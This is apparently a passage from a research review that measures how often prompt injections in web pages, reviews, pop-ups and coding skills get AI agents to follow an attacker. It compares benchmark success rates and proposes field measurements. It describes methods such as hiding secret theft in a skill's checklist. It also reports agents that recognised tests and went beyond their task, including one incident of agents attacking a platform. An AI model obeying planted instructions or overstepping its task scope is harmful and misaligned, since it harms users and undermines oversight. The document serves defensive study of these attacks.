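| WASP | Refer to the user's request | Agent begins to follow | 16.7–85.7% |
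| WASP | Refer to the user's request | Attacker's goal completed | 0–16.7% |
| TRAP | Put persuasive text on cloned sites | One click | 13–43% |
| StakeBench, indirect attacks | Put text in shop reviews and descriptions | Attacker's goal completed | 41.7–68.6% |

The two tests that used text found on real pages agree fairly well, with success rates between 0.2 and 4 percent. They used different models, tasks and checks, so the agreement is some evidence that current models seldom follow the instructions people have planted so far.

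The two rows for Chen and colleagues show most clearly how much persistence helps the attacker, because both use the same models and tasks. The attacker eventually succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks.

WASP's two rows differ only in how they define success. StakeBench's rates are high largely because the attacker's goal was often a purchase. Most of the rates in this table don't meet Chouldechova and colleagues' standard for ranking models.

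Even a single contest can produce very different success rates for the same model. Dziemian and colleagues report three rates for each model in the Gray Swan contest.

| What the rate measures | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% | 100% |
| Collected successful attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

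Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus when success is measured per attempt, but less than three times as vulnerable when it is measured per scenario. A company needs the scenario rate to judge whether an attacker could ever get through, and the attempt rate to estimate the damage from many unrelated attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that even a low success rate matters when an agent processes thousands of outside inputs a day. Whether it does depends on *h*, the share of inputs that are hostile. If 1,000 inputs were all hostile and each had a 0.5 percent chance of success, about five attacks would succeed. If the inputs were random pages with injections at the census rate, the expected number of successes would be about 0.00004.

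### An audit of published browser attacks

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) asked whether attacks from earlier papers still work on newer models. Saban built eight artificial sites, including a bank, a forum and a staff portal, and wrote 56 attack templates by hand. The benchmark has 793 episodes, each a single run of an agent on a task.

Of these, 564 were one-step tasks on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in 6.5 percent of them, almost always by telling the agent that its task was already finished. Only 158 episodes used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Saban excluded 18 of those because the expected answer to a banking task was out of date. The checker had counted two of the 18 as successful attacks. No attack succeeded in the remaining 140 episodes, which gives a 95 percent upper limit of 2.6 percent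 on the success rate. The published counts imply that four of the 140 contained no attack, but leaving those out barely changes the limit.

Saban tested whether a defensive system prompt explained this by varying the prompt from a warning that all page content was untrusted to an instruction to follow any notices on the page. Sonnet 4.6 resisted in all 24 of these episodes. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training.

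Forty of the episodes used templates modelled on WASP, TRAP, MUZZLE and RL-Hammer, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. All 40 attacks failed. Saban approximated the templates from the descriptions in the papers, so the result doesn't show that the original text would fail too. The agent also failed its ordinary task in 12 of the 40 episodes. Zero successes in the other 28 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 12 percent, close to the 13 percent that TRAP found for GPT-5.

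Saban attributes the high rates in the literature mainly to wording that a program has optimised. That explanation fits RL-Hammer, whose unnatural text succeeded against GPT-4o 98 percent of the time, but it fits WASP and TRAP less well because both relied on templates. For those two, newer models and different tasks probably explain more of the gap. Saban cites Anthropic's own browser test, in which the attack success rate fell from 49.36 percent for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

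Saban also tried a simple automated attacker, which added random strings of tokens to five of the templates. It failed in all 100 runs, but it had only five tries for each combination of task and template. Each try scored 1 for success or 0 for failure, so the failures gave no information about which strings had come closer. The search by Nasr and colleagues took a median of 58 queries to succeed against an undefended GPT-5 Mini. Saban accepts that a stronger attacker might well succeed.

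The audit also covers whether anyone could repeat the published results. According to Saban, four of six papers attacked models that have since been retired and did not release their optimised attack text. The accompanying table, however, lists only WASP's target as wholly unavailable. Researchers who have neither the original model nor the attack text can't tell whether a lower success rate comes from a better model or a weaker attack.

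### Browser pages and coding skills

The same two models did far worse on SkillBench, a companion test of coding agents. In this test, a user loads a skill, which is a file of instructions for a programming task, and the skill's author has hidden a harmful step in it. One method hid the theft of secrets in a long checklist of normal programming steps and succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 runs. The other two methods tried against Sonnet 4.6 never worked, so the overall rate was 33.3 percent (40 of 120 runs). Against GPT-5.4, the best method succeeded in 79 of 100 runs, and the overall rate across six methods was 66.8 percent.

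Saban infers that developers have trained models to resist injection mainly on web pages, and that this resistance hasn't spread to other uses. But the comparison changes more than the setting, because a user loads a skill for the agent to follow, whereas nobody expects an agent to obey a web page. Saban replies that an innocent user relies on a stranger's text in both cases. That is true, but the agent has a better reason to trust the skill.

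In the Gray Swan contest, attacks succeeded least often in the coding setting. Those injections were in places such as code comments and configuration files, where an agent has less reason to follow instructions. Together, the two results suggest that how text reaches an agent matters more than whether the agent is coding or browsing.

Saban tested browser attacks in 50 further runs, using pages from VPI-Bench, a set of attacks that the agent sees on screen. The two models began the attacker's task in one of 30 runs with hostile pop-ups and in five of 20 with hostile emails or chat messages.

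### Reasons the rates may be too high or too low

Some tests, including the Gray Swan contest and WASP, give the attacker too much knowledge. Real attackers can learn some of it by practising on the same agent. They can also infer much about an agent's task from where the text appears, since most agents reading a thread about laptops are probably comparing laptops.

Tests of text copied from real pages have the opposite weakness, because much of that text is crude. A few good attacks could change the average considerably. Suppose that 99 of every 100 injections GPT-5.5 meets are like the original ones Chen and colleagues collected, which succeeded against it 0.49 percent of the time, and that the hundredth is as effective as their final rewritten versions, at 65.2 percent. The overall success rate would be

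0.99 × 0.49% + 0.01 × 65.2% ≈ 1.1%,

and the one good injection in 100 would account for 57 percent of the successes. This assumes that the attacker had prepared it for the task the user actually gave, which would be difficult in practice.

A weak agent can make a test look reassuring, because an agent that can barely use the site can't do much for an attacker. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all 20 attacks when Saban ran it on the imitations of published techniques, but it also completed only one of the 20 ordinary tasks. Weakness can also make exposure look worse than it is. GPT-4o completed none of Saban's multi-step tasks, and the one attack recorded as a success against it was an instruction to stop, which changed nothing because the agent would have failed anyway.

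Measuring attack success only in runs where the agent finishes the user's task removes some of this distortion, but it also excludes attacks that succeed by diverting the agent from that task. A better check is to test whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when given it as an ordinary request, as MUZZLE does.

The test site can also prevent an attack from finishing. In the VPI-Bench runs, agents went to real file-sharing or email services and stopped at the login page. An attacker who built a fake login page would not face that obstacle.

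### Whether agents recognise a test

An agent that realises it is in a test might behave more carefully than it would in real use. Some evidence suggests that agents notice when they are being tested, but it comes from tests of other behaviour, not injection.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures whether agents take unwanted steps because those steps would help them reach another goal. The researchers searched the responses and readable reasoning from 1,680 runs for signs that a model had recognised a test. Most matches were innocent, such as mentions of a simulated service that was part of the task. In most of the clear cases, the model refused or completed the task safely, but in one it showed the unwanted behaviour. The search could not detect recognition that a model didn't write down, so nobody knows how many cases it missed.

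Recognising a test doesn't always make an agent more careful. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) recreates an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents in the reproduction often wrote that their task looked artificial. One model, GLM 5.2, decided that its abilities were being tested, which led it to try methods outside the scope of its task. OpenAI's agents had also recognised a well-known test environment during the real incident.

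Neither study shows how much an attack's success rate changes when the agent recognizes that it is being tested. A tester could measure that by running the same attacks with and without obvious signs of a test. Saban's attack templates, for example, use web addresses ending in .test, which internet standards reserve for testing. Repeating the runs with ordinary-looking addresses on a closed network would show whether the ending affected the results.

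### What simulations can establish

One successful simulated attack proves that an attack is possible against the tested agent with the same page representation and permissions. Repeated failures can put an upper bound on how often the tested attacks work, but they can't prove that an attack is impossible.

Simulations are also good for comparisons, because the tester can change one thing and keep the rest constant. This makes Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 useful, even though they don't predict how often attacks will happen. The same method can show whether an update has made an agent easier to attack.

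Small regressions take many runs to find. A tester needs about 2,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1 to 2 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Saban used 20 runs per model for the imitations of published attacks, which is enough to detect only a very large change.

### Field measurements that would supply the rest

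A researcher could use decoy pages to measure how often injections survive conversion and agents follow them. Each page would contain a harmless request, such as opening a certain web address, with a different address for each hiding place so that the researcher could tell whether an agent had followed the request in white text or the one in an HTML comment. The researcher would also need to count the agents that loaded each page and publish a control page with an ordinary link. If agents visited each page 10,000 times and followed the planted request 400 times and the ordinary link 100 times, the injection would account for about 3 percentage points of the 4% rate.

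Some website owners may already have part of this data. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 honeypot injections on only 41 pages, and the owners of those pages could use their logs to count the AI visitors that complied. Counting the agents that did not comply would be harder, because some agents look like ordinary browsers.

Tracking links in posts could measure delivery on social platforms. Many visitors followed the links Zenity posted on Moltbook, but the clicks did not show how many agents had read the posts without following the links. Moltbook could supply that number, because agents fetch posts with individual keys and it could record which posts it sent to each key. Researchers could then publish the same link from different accounts at random times, with and without persuasive text, to separate the effect of a post's ranking from that of its wording.

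Developers could measure all four factors from their own logs by counting the pages their agents read, the injections that reached the model, the times an injection changed what the agent did, and the harmful actions the agent completed. Separate counts for search results, comments and social feeds would show which sources pose the most danger.

These logs usually record only what a detector flags, so people would have to check some unflagged pages to find what it misses. At the census rate, a random sample would need about 124,000 pages to contain one injection on average. The developer could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from places where strangers can post, then adjusting the result for how often agents read those places.

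User complaints are a poor measure of successful attacks, because an agent can hide a harmful action behind a normal answer. Reviewers would have to compare a sample of the agent's actions with what users asked for. If they found no harmful actions in a random sample of one million tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million, at the 95 percent confidence level. For a service that handles 100 million tasks a day, that would be about 300 successful attacks a day.
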